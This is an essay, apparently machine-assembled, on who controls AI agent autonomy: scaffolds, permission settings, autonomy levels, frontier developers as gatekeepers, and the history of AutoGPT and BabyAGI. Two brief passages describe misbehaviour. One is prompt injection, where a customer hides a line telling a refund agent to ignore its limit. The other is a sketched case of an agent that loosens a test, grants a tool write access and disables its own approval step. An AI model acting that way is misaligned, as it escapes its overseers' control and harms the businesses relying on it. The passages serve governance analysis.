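# Who decides how autonomous AI agents are: frontier developers or the builders downstream

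## How models, scaffolds and permissions together make an AI agent autonomous

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It might run code, browse the web, send messages or move money, using the result of each step to choose the next. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue the text it receives. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. Thousands of other firms and individuals build software around these models and deploy the resulting agents. An agent's autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. It depends on choices made by both the frontier developers and these downstream builders, and it is not obvious whose choices matter most.

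The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes what the customer gets. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use, which describes what determines the next step. An automated workflow with every step fixed in advance could meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's.

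### From text to action

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) starts its account of agents from the fact that a language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Suppose a shop gives a model an email from a customer whose $40 kettle arrived broken. The model can write an apology. It can also write "refund this customer $40", but no refund will be made, because the model has no connection to the shop's payment system. It also keeps no record of the complaint after answering, and it will not return to the matter unless somebody sends it more text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) conclude in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a language model alone is not an agent.

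The missing parts come from a scaffold, the software around the model, which many engineers call a harness. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for what a programmer assembles before a run and "harness" for the program that executes the run, but Gertler and colleagues point out that the two overlap in practice.

The core of any scaffold is a loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the goal, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. If the model's reply includes a tool request in a format the scaffold can recognise, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or on the number of rounds. In the kettle case, the model would produce a line naming the refund tool, the order number and the amount, and ordinary software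 would make the payment. Code therefore always sits between what the model writes and what happens in the world, and whoever controls that code can run the request, hold it or discard it.

Memory is the next addition: progress notes, summaries and saved files that let an agent pick up on Tuesday what it left on Monday. Then there is the trigger, whatever starts the loop. Often that is a person typing a request, but it can equally be a timer or an incoming message, and then the agent starts work with nobody present. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use Claude, system status checks that run on a recurring "heartbeat" scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy, near the top of the range, and only 1.1 for risk. (Claude did the scoring.)

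How much of this a scaffold has to supply changes over time. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that scaffolds are built on assumptions about what a model cannot do unaided, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Developers also now train models using particular scaffolds, which further blurs the line between model and scaffold.

### What permission settings add

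Every tool request passes through the scaffold, so the scaffold can apply different rules, called permission settings, to different requests. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users of Anthropic's own apps can set each action to always allow, needs approval or block. A user can, for example, let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy also varies how long permission lasts. It reads files without asking, while permission to edit files lasts for one session and permission to run a given command can last for the whole project, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents.

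A permission rule differs from an instruction, even when the wording is the same. The model will probably follow "Never refund more than $50" in its prompt, but the same limit in the refund tool's code holds whatever the model writes. Gertler and colleagues draw this distinction, classing standing instructions as guidance and leaving mandatory checks to controls outside the model's discretion. The distinction matters most when the agent reads text from strangers. A customer could hide a line in a complaint telling the agent to disregard its limit, an attack known as prompt injection, and Anthropic acknowledges that its training, monitoring and outside testing together do not guarantee protection against it.

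Permissions also differ from a sandbox, the technical boundary around the files, networks and programs an agent can reach. An agent in a secure sandbox can still delete everything in its workspace if the permission settings allow it. Approval rules, however cautious, don't help once a process has escaped the sandbox.

An agent can also have more autonomy than its settings suggest. When a task requires dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop reading the requests, as Anthropic found with its own products. Its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast replies may mean that people are approving without checking. Some agents can also change their own settings. Gertler and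 colleagues describe coding agents that write parts of their own harness, and sketch a case in which an agent, through a series of edits that each look minor, loosens a test, then gives a new tool write access, then turns off the approval that governed the tool.

### Autonomy is a choice within limits that capability sets

Capability is what a model can do with suitable tools and instructions, whether or not it is allowed to do it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a separate design decision, made about an agent whose capabilities are already fixed. They also distinguish autonomy from an agent's reach, the range of things it can do. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can process figures all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy but very little reach. An agent that has a full set of tools but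 must check with its user before acting has wide reach and low autonomy. IMDA makes nearly the same distinction between an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone is a matter of reach; a bank transfer, for example, is just as hard to reverse after a person has approved it.

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels, each named for the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, they use the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

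1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and completes lines of code.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and they split the work, with the user perhaps keeping the data analysis. The user can take over any part at any moment.
3. **Consultant.** The agent does most of the planning and the work, and comes back to the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but cannot take the controls.
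4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions need a signature.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything and writes a log. The user can read the log and press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues place Microsoft Copilot at the first level and the coding agent Devin at the fourth, judging both as they stood in June 2025. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and a new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate. That fits the idea that autonomy is a feature of a deployment, and a model straight from its developer has no level on this scale.

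Other writers tie autonomy more closely to what the system can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the six-step scale for self-driving cars, and most of its steps describe what the AI system "can" do, from a single automated task to all tasks without oversight. With that wording, a better model seems to move up the scale even if nothing else changes. But the paper also notes that one model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and the scaffold of tools on top of it, so the disagreement is partly about wording. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) leaves room for both views. It treats a system's performance as distinct from how far it acts as an agent, but allows that better performance may "unlock" such action in some contexts.

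Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's autonomy by running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding help in stages until it passes. An agent that passes alone counts as level five. Their definition of autonomy excludes capability, but a stronger model will pass alone more often, so the measured level still depends on capability.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most workable account of how the two relate. Its authors work at the oil company ExxonMobil, which has to approve agents before using them, and they rate what an agent can do and what it may do on two separate scales. The capability rating sets the agent's maximum autonomy. How far below that maximum it operates is a decision about risk, whether its actions can be reversed, and who will answer for them. Zheng and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who is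 able to do a job but still needs a manager's signature. They rated one of their own data-engineering agents high on capability but deliberately held it at a lower level of autonomy. They expect most real applications to stay in the lower three of their five levels.

A model's capability determines how much autonomy is worth granting, but somebody still has to grant it. No technical barrier prevents somebody from giving a weak model full control of a payment system, even though it would do the job badly.

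### Who can raise or lower it

Shavit and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant whose user asks it to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable. The company that built the assistant could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have declined to let the assistant make purchases. The airline could have required a human to confirm the booking.

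For the question of who sets autonomy, Shavit and colleagues' middle party, the "system deployer", lumps together several businesses that are often separate. IMDA split platform providers from application developers in the May 2026 version of its framework, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Five parties are worth telling apart:

- The **model developer** trains the model and so influences how readily it stops to ask. Anthropic, for instance, puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing. The developer also writes the usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may use the model for.
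- The **scaffold author** writes the loop, decides what can trigger it and picks the default permissions. Claude Code by default requires the user to approve each action.
- An **agent platform** is a cloud or business-software service on which customers build, host and run agents. It decides which tools and permission options its customers get.
- The **deployer** puts the agent to work on real tasks, connects it to real accounts and sets its spending limits.
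- The **user** gives the agent its goal, and approves, interrupts or ignores it from there.

One company can hold several of these positions. Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, and a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both scaffold author and deployer. Anthropic's usage study found that the model, the user and the product together shape autonomy.

How much the developer can control and see depends heavily on how others access the model. Many use an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on its provider's servers. Even when the scaffold runs on someone else's computer, each turn of its loop sends a request to the provider and waits for the reply, so the provider can refuse a request or close the account. But the provider has a limited view of what the agent is doing. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group separate API requests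 into sessions.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produced. A deployer can run the model on its own machines and train it further so that it pauses less often. The developer does not receive the requests sent to the model and cannot recall the copies. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot enforce it by closing an account. Some customers pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model and use it through that company's API. If the host cuts them off, they can use the same model elsewhere.

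### One model, three ways to handle refunds

The shop in the broken kettle example could use the same model in three set-ups. In the first, a clerk opens a complaint and the model drafts a reply, which the clerk edits and sends. In the second, the agent looks up the order, checks the shop's policy and proposes a refund, which is paid when the clerk approves it. In the third, an incoming email starts the agent, which pays refunds of up to $50 on its own and passes larger ones to staff.

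| Setting | Drafts replies | Proposes refunds | Pays up to a limit | Who could have chosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | Clerk opens a complaint | Clerk opens a complaint | Incoming email | Scaffold author, by supporting email triggers; deployer, by connecting the inbox |
| Tools | Order records | Order records, refund tool | Order records, refund tool | Platform, by offering the refund tool; deployer, by giving the agent access to it |
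| Approval | Clerk sends every reply | Clerk approves every refund | Staff approve refunds above $50 | Deployer; scaffold author or platform, through the default; clerk, if the deployer leaves the setting open |
| Spending limit | None needed | None needed | $50 per refund | Deployer; platform, if it caps payments |
| Readiness to stop and ask about an unclear complaint | Same | Same | Same | Model developer, through training |

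In the first set-up the clerk is an operator. The second is harder to classify. IMDA, whose own grades draw on the five levels, counts approval before a payment as collaboration, but a clerk who only signs looks more like Feng's approver. With the email-driven agent, staff are approvers above $50 and observers below it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which arguably makes the customer the user here, although the customer has none of the controls that go with the role.

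The shop can move from the first column to the third without telling the model's developer. If the shop uses an API, the developer could ban unattended payments and close the accounts of customers who break the rule, but it would struggle to identify them. In the second and third set-ups, the model makes the same request to the same refund tool for the same $40, and the shop's software determines whether a clerk must approve it before the money goes out. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its own data, noting that an agent that looks autonomous from the API may have a person reviewing its work downstream.

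## The argument that a few frontier developers could restrain agent autonomy

The shop in the refund example decided how much its agent could do alone, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If those companies all required a person's approval before an agent moved money or deleted records, and closed the accounts of customers who ignored the rule, they might settle the question for everyone downstream. That conclusion rests on five premises:

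1. Consequential autonomy needs frontier capability. An agent can do great good or harm unsupervised only if its model is among the best available.
2. Few developers have frontier capability.
3. Those developers can see what others build on their models, and can block it.
4. No good substitute for their models lies outside their reach.
5. They want to restrain autonomy.

Premises 1 to 4 together give developers the power to restrain agents. Premise 5 gives them a reason to use it.

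### What each premise has to mean

Premise 1 can't be about autonomy as such, which Feng and colleagues treat as separate from capability, so its truth depends on what counts as "consequential." It may well hold for an agent that breaks into company networks or runs a business unattended for a month, but it is false for one that refunds kettles. It also stops being true one task at a time, because work that needs the best model this year may need only an ordinary one next year. If premise 1 fails but the other four hold, weak models can do consequential things, but the same few companies control those models too. The companies could still restrain agents, though they would have to police their old, cheap models as closely as their newest.

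Premise 2 is about the number of separate decision-makers. There are fewer of them than there are products, but they may be harder to bring together than their number suggests. Ten agent products built on Claude add only one decision-maker at the model level, Anthropic. Two developers in rival countries count as two, and their governments may not want them to cooperate. A hundred frontier developers could still restrain agent autonomy if all were willing and able to restrain their own customers. But each would have to trust the other ninety-nine, and would probably want a law to hold them to it.

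Premise 3 requires a developer to recognise autonomy, and the shop's refunds showed how hard that is to do through an API. A developer that can't tell supervised agents from unsupervised ones can still train the model to stop and ask more often, refuse whole categories of work, or keep the model for its own products. Each of these also restricts customers who supervise their agents carefully.

Premise 4 covers open-weight models, developers who decline to go along, and copies stolen or reproduced by training on a model's outputs. A substitute only has to be good enough for the job at a tolerable price, so premise 4 gets weaker wherever premise 1 does. If only premise 4 fails, a blocked customer switches models and runs the agent anyway. Restraint then delays the agent by about the capability lag, the months an open-weight model takes to catch up with a closed one. The developer also loses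 whatever ability it had to observe the agent.

Premise 5 is a strong assumption because it requires developers to want limits on autonomy in particular, and to keep wanting them when customers will pay for fewer interruptions and a rival is offering exactly that. General statements of caution are weak evidence that they would. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. That is good evidence that a small group can agree quickly, but the endorsement concerns how fast the labs improve their models and leaves open how much freedom their customers may give to agents.

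If only premise 5 fails, the means of control exist but nobody uses them. That is probably the easiest failure to repair, because a government can order a company to use a power it has, but no order can give a company power over a model that people have already downloaded.

### Why the number of developers matters

Economists traditionally treat the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the amount, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

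Frontier developers matter because any one of them could supply every builder, so restraint among them looks like a weakest-link problem. If all but one forbid unattended payments, the remaining one can sell them to every builder who wants them, serving thousands at once through the same API. Harm from careless deployers mostly adds up one business at a time. A shop whose agent issues bad refunds doesn't affect other shops, unless the agent is dangerous enough to do enormous damage alone.

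If each of *n* developers independently holds back with probability *p*, all of them hold back with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* at 0.95, that probability is about 0.86 for three developers and about 0.21 for thirty. Each of the thirty would have to hold back with probability 0.995 for all of them to do so with probability 0.86.

Repeated decisions reduce the chance that every developer holds back, just as adding developers does. If three developers each decide anew at ten model releases, they make thirty decisions, and the chance that they hold back every time is again 0.21.

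Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, without calculations, about deploying AI systems that might seek power. Even if most developers are careful, a larger group is more likely to include some that are overconfident, greedy or subject to weaker laws. Carlsmith adds that developers who spend less on safety may improve their systems faster, in which case the least careful developers would have the strongest systems. But competition in pharmaceuticals has not produced a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and liability have raised minimum standards, and Carlsmith treats the outcome for AI as an empirical question.

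The independence assumption is wrong because developers hire from one another, compete for the same customers and read one another's announcements. The table keeps each developer's overall chance of holding back at 0.95 and changes only how their decisions are related.

| How the decisions are related | All of 3 hold back | All of 30 hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 4% chance of a shared pressure that makes everyone give way, otherwise independent | 0.93 | 0.70 |
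| Everyone copies one leader | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The number of developers matters less the more alike they are. If they all copied one leader, thirty developers would be as safe as three, and how safe they were would depend on the leader.

Developers can also copy a rival that loosens its limits, which the table leaves out. Under a pure weakest-link rule, a developer that is stricter than its laxest rival adds nothing to total restraint, so when one company loosens its limits, the others lose their reason to stay strict. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

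Hirshleifer's own result is more encouraging. Voluntary provision falls short by much less under a weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) strongly confirmed this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The result applies only partly to AI developers. Somebody who neglects a link in a shared chain suffers when it breaks and gains little beyond the saved effort, whereas a developer that loosens its rules gains the customers its rivals turned away, and much of any harm falls on other people. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a disaster caused by one careless developer could bring public anger and heavy regulation on the whole industry.

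The model also assumes that a single defector is enough to end restraint, which is true only if its product is a near substitute. If three of thirty developers are at the frontier, and a defector from the other twenty-seven has a one-in-five chance of having a model good enough to matter, restraint survives with probability 0.95³ × 0.99²⁷, or about 0.65, instead of 0.21. One in five may be too high for an agent that breaks into well-defended networks. It is far too low for an agent that answers shop emails, where nearly all thirty developers could offer a close substitute.

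### Gatekeepers and structured access

Lawyers have thought about control at a narrow point for longer than AI developers have. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should penalise people who did not commit a wrong but could have stopped it by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant whose signature a fraud requires. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for penalising gatekeepers: practicable penalties on the wrongdoers can't deter serious misconduct; gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to step in; they "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoers want and the market offers them as alternatives; and legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

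The condition about reliability combines three of the five premises in one clause. "Can" refers to the power to see and block, "will" to the wish to restrain, and "market alternatives" to the substitutes. The condition about incentives explains why a government might act even if developers have the power. The law would add nothing if developers already wanted to restrain agents enough.

The theory fits autonomy badly in one respect, because Kraakman was writing about misconduct and running an agent without supervision usually isn't misconduct. Whether it is reckless depends on the task. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away people who fail a simple test, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence what it does. A company can act as a bouncer when it closes a known fraudster's account. Deciding whether a hospital's scheduling agent may cancel appointments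 on its own takes a chaperone, and a company with a very large number of API customers can't know them all that well.

Liability law could also discourage frontier developers from monitoring agents closely. In 1991 a US court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor of a newsletter that allegedly defamed someone. In 1995 a New York court held another service, Prodigy, to the stricter standard for publishers because it screened its message boards, while accepting that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress overrode that decision by statute the next year, but an AI developer could face the same incentive if monitoring agents made it liable for them. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which is about corporate wrongdoing, raises a more general doubt. It argues that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing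 at a lower cost than the alternatives, which is hard to establish. For agents, the obvious alternative is to fine the deployer.

Restraint by a few frontier developers also depends on builders having to go through them. Zittrain traces how US law relied on companies that carried, hosted or indexed other people's material as gatekeepers, until file-sharing software removed many of them. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed such software, but by Zittrain's account the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such programs. The newest ones had no central service to shut down. Open-weight models pose the same difficulty. Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to software makers and ask them to build in ways of recalling or altering their programs. For agents, that would mean the scaffold authors.

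*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers should control access to their AI models by letting people use a model without giving them a file they could copy. The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who uses the model and for what, either through the model's training or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. Both are easier to apply when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can also change the rules later.

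Withholding part of a release is a poor alternative. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but anyone determined enough could find replacement code online. Shevlane thinks no amount of disclosure can limit users to good uses, since they know either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it however they like.

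Shevlane's main example, OpenAI's GPT-3, came with something close to a limit on autonomy. OpenAI sorted uses into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case. It discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots, though a bot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. So a developer can set rules on how open-ended a customer's product may be. But in November 2022 OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. Such rules last only as long as the developer wants them, so the argument relies on premise 5 to establish that developers do.

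### Spreading the duties instead

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI instead divided the work of keeping agents safe among the developer, deployer and user. Any of them, or the airline, could have prevented the unwanted plane ticket to Japan. If each of the four independently had a 50% chance of catching the mistake, all four would miss it one time in sixteen.

In Hirshleifer's terms, restraint across developers is a weakest-link problem, only as strong as the least careful developer. Within a single deployment, one careful party is enough, which is closer to his best-shot rule. In his theory and in later experiments, people are most tempted to leave the work to someone else under that rule. Shavit and colleagues described the same problem in legal terms, noting that each party could plausibly blame the others for the agent's mistaken ticket purchase. They want at least one person or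 organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

Shavit and colleagues put much of the control over autonomy downstream. The developer trains sensible defaults into the model, such as an assumption that users would rather not spend money. The deployer gives users enough context to judge an approval request, and can make a long-running agent time out until a person reauthorises it. It may also run a second AI system to monitor the first, and it makes sure users can always switch the agent off. Users decide what to delegate. Shavit and colleagues would even let the owner of the chips shut the agent down as a backup.

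OpenAI has good reasons for wanting other companies to share the responsibility, though it also has an obvious interest in this because it sells models. The deployer often knows the field better than the developer does, and no developer can guarantee how its model will behave in every system a customer builds. The right split also depends on how the agent is used. If an agent makes medical diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the doctor when it is used in a hospital, and more on the app's maker when it is a consumer product.

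Competition also weakens this scheme. Shavit and colleagues imagine a software company that thinks a rival is using coding agents without supervision. It does the same to keep up, and every firm ends up with insecure code that none of them wanted. They also expect deployers in competitive markets to reduce monitoring so they can undercut one another on price. Frontier developers face the same pressures, but there are far more deployers.

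The two approaches can work together. A developer could make the deployer's duties a condition of access, so that a shop loses its account if it lets an agent pay large refunds without a signature. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, would not go that far. Wang accepts that developers should hold back dangerous capabilities, because they see the danger earliest, but argues that the organisation that bears the consequences of an action should have the final say over it. A developer that ruled on individual actions would hold what Wang calls "authority without consequence", and it wouldn't know the customer's contracts, local rules or chain of approval. This is the chaperone problem again. It is a strong objection to developers setting autonomy case by case, but a weaker one to a few flat prohibitions, which a developer can write without knowing each customer's business.

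### Power over everyone who uses the models

A developer that can restrain every agent built on its models also has power over every person and business that relies on those agents. Shevlane calls this an obvious criticism. Developers may judge badly, they have a commercial interest in what they decide, and they may not have to explain themselves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that developers' guardrails work as rules for people all over the world without the backing of any identifiable political community. Governments may also want the controls for themselves. Shavit and colleagues worry that authoritarian governments could use the monitoring of agents for centralised control, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a contest over whether a company may refuse to provide its service to the state for lawful uses.

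Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies, rather than the developer, could set the rules on who gets which capabilities under structured access, as governments already bar shops from selling alcohol to children. Shevlane also argues that giving everyone the model would not spread the power that critics have in mind, because each user could use the model as they liked but would have no say over how anybody else used it. Nor would the weak necessarily gain most, since an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss, even if it is freely available.

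The second part is convincing but incomplete, because downloaders do gain the ability to leave. A business with a usable alternative doesn't have to accept a developer's terms. The first part describes an arrangement that somebody would have to build. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders who disagree with a frontier lab can mostly ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

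*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) gives a more exact test of when a provider's power threatens people's rights. The danger is greatest when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody affected can get an effective review. The argument for restraint by developers assumes something very like the first two conditions. If agents didn't matter, there would be little point in restraining them, and if customers could easily replace the provider, premise 4 would be false. The argument doesn't assume opacity or a lack of review. A developer could publish its rules on unattended agents, give reasons when it closes an account, and let an outside body hear appeals, and still keep all the control that the five premises describe.

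## Whether autonomy comes from the scaffold or the model: AutoGPT and what followed

The first premise of the argument for restraint is that consequential autonomy needs a frontier model. If a scaffold could turn an ordinary model into a capable unsupervised agent, anyone who can write software could supply what the frontier developers held back, and the developers' restraint would achieve little. In spring 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4, then its best model, hobbyists ran an early test of whether a scaffold could do this.

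### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a small venture capital firm, noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as co-founder of their start-ups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run an entire company. Nakajima shared a prototype on 28 March 2023. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that a friend nicknamed it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, and that Nakajima then saw it would work better as a general assistant than as a company founder. Nakajima was not a software developer, and the script in the BabyAGI repository had only 105 lines of code.

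The user gave the script an objective and a first task. The objective might be to find out why customers return a shop's kettles, and the first task to draw up a plan. The script then ran a loop, which Konwinski (2023) copied from the project's own description in *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*:

1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Send it to OpenAI's model along with the objective and the results of related earlier tasks. The model's reply counts as the result.
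3. Store the result in Pinecone, a database that finds entries with similar meanings, so that later steps can retrieve it.
4. Show the model the result and ask for new tasks, such as comparing return rates by supplier.
5. Ask the model to put the list in order of priority, then go back to the first step.

BabyAGI's loop had no stopping condition. Each step used the same model with a different prompt, though enthusiasts described the steps as the work of several cooperating agents. The prompt for the second step in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, a later version of the program, begins "You are an AI who performs one task". Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East that the loop copied an ordinary working day, in which a person starts on the first item in the morning, adds tasks as they come up, and reorders the list at night.

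Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a history written that April, points out that none of this involved training a model. The hobbyists put existing prompting techniques in a loop. One of the main ones was ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues had published in 2022. A ReAct prompt makes the model alternate between reasoning and an action, such as a Wikipedia search, reading each result before it reasons again. On two tests of interactive decision-making, ReAct beat systems trained specially through imitation or trial and error. MRKL, from the company AI21, had a model pass questions to specialised modules such as a calculator or a database.

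Nakajima's first version could not act on its answers, so a task such as "email the ten customers who returned a kettle" would have produced only text.

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small software company in Edinburgh, published AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. It had about 7,300 lines of code and could browse the web, copy code repositories, start further agents and post tweets. In Richards's demonstration, its sole goal was to increase the user's net worth. By default AutoGPT asked the user to approve each step, but it had a "continuous mode" that ran without approval, for a set number of steps or indefinitely. The first widely popular agent scaffold therefore already let its user choose full autonomy, and OpenAI had no part in the choice. AutoGPT topped GitHub's list of trending projects that April. By November 2026 it had 187,900 stars, which GitHub users give much as they would save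 a bookmark, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026).

### Why these agents mostly failed

According to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, AutoGPT became distracted by side issues, invented facts and then acted on them, and sometimes shut down before finishing. Part of the trouble was that GPT-4 could read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent lost track of what it had done and attempted the same task again. AutoGPT was also expensive to run. At GPT-4's early price of 3 cents per thousand tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), a 50-step run that sent 6,000 tokens each time cost $9 for input alone.

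In a more systematic test, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) gave four agents tasks that a system would need to master to spread and maintain itself without human help. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), the agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as searching a file system for a password, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

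Long tasks also magnify small error rates. If an agent must get every step right, its mistakes are independent, and nobody corrects them, then an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. This is the same formula used earlier for the odds of thirty developers all holding back.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
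| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time looks impressive in a demonstration of one or two steps, but fails nearly two-thirds of the time on a task of twenty. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% more than doubles its chance of finishing that task, and makes it about sixty times as likely to finish a task of a hundred steps.

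Real agents aren't quite so fragile, because some steps don't matter and some mistakes can be repaired. If an agent notices and fixes four out of five of its errors, a step that succeeds 95% of the time effectively succeeds 99% of the time. A person approving each action can also catch errors, which is one reason AutoGPT's default of asking for approval made sense. In 2023, though, the model had to notice its own mistakes, and the loop often fed those mistakes back to it as established facts.

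OpenAI did little about any of this, though it could have closed users' accounts. It supplied the model and charged for each request, and users needed a paid OpenAI account and a key to run AutoGPT. Kahn discussed the risks of fraud, cyberattacks and unintended purchases, but reported no move by OpenAI against either project. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, told Kahn that the most immediate danger was an accidental bill from OpenAI. Meanwhile, the company was expanding what its own chatbot could do. Its plugins let ChatGPT use services such as Slack and Zapier, and it was testing a web browser and a tool for running code.

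OpenAI probably had little reason to restrain agents that couldn't set up a Bitcoin wallet, but it could still stop them by withdrawing the model they ran on. When it removed GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, anyone still running an original BabyAGI on GPT-4 would have had to find another model.

### How skills moved from the scaffold into the model

In April 2023 it looked as if the scaffold would matter more than training. Latent Space ranked ReAct, which needs only a prompt, above Toolformer, a model that researchers at Meta and a Spanish university had trained to use tools. It argued that whenever someone fine-tunes a model for a job, software engineers can build a less efficient alternative sooner on top of an existing model.

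Toolformer was nevertheless a step toward building tool use into the model itself. Its training taught it when to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.1% of the computation used to train the original model. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3's training had used about twenty times as much computation as the original model's. To build WebGPT in 2021, OpenAI had similarly recorded about 6,200 examples of people answering questions with a web browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. It also trained a second model to predict which answers people preferred, and used those predictions to improve the first by reinforcement learning.

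Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results instead of showing it what to copy. Developers have since applied it to whole tasks with many steps. The model might get a code repository with a bug in it, a command line, and as many actions as it needs. An automatic check, such as a set of software tests, scores the outcome, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Since the reward depends on the final result, the model can learn any habit that helps, such as splitting a job into parts, rereading an error message, abandoning a bad approach, or checking its work before it stops. BabyAGI's separate prompts for planning and ranking were meant to impose several of these habits from outside the model.

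Today's smallest scaffolds leave nearly all the planning and task tracking to the model. mini-SWE-agent, which its makers describe as a 100-line agent, gives the model only a command line, with no planner, ranked task list or database. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran it with Claude Opus 5.5 on 45 software problems that human annotators had judged would take more than an hour to fix, and it solved 37. The comparison with BabyAGI is loose because BabyAGI attempted very different tasks, but the two scaffolds are about the same size, so the amount of code can't account for much of the difference in what the agents could do.

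Training inside one scaffold can also leave a model dependent on it. Thangarajah and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, found that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold could lose as much as 29 percentage points when moved to another. A frontier developer that trains its model inside its own agent product could gain an advantage that outside builders would struggle to match.

### Measuring what a scaffold adds

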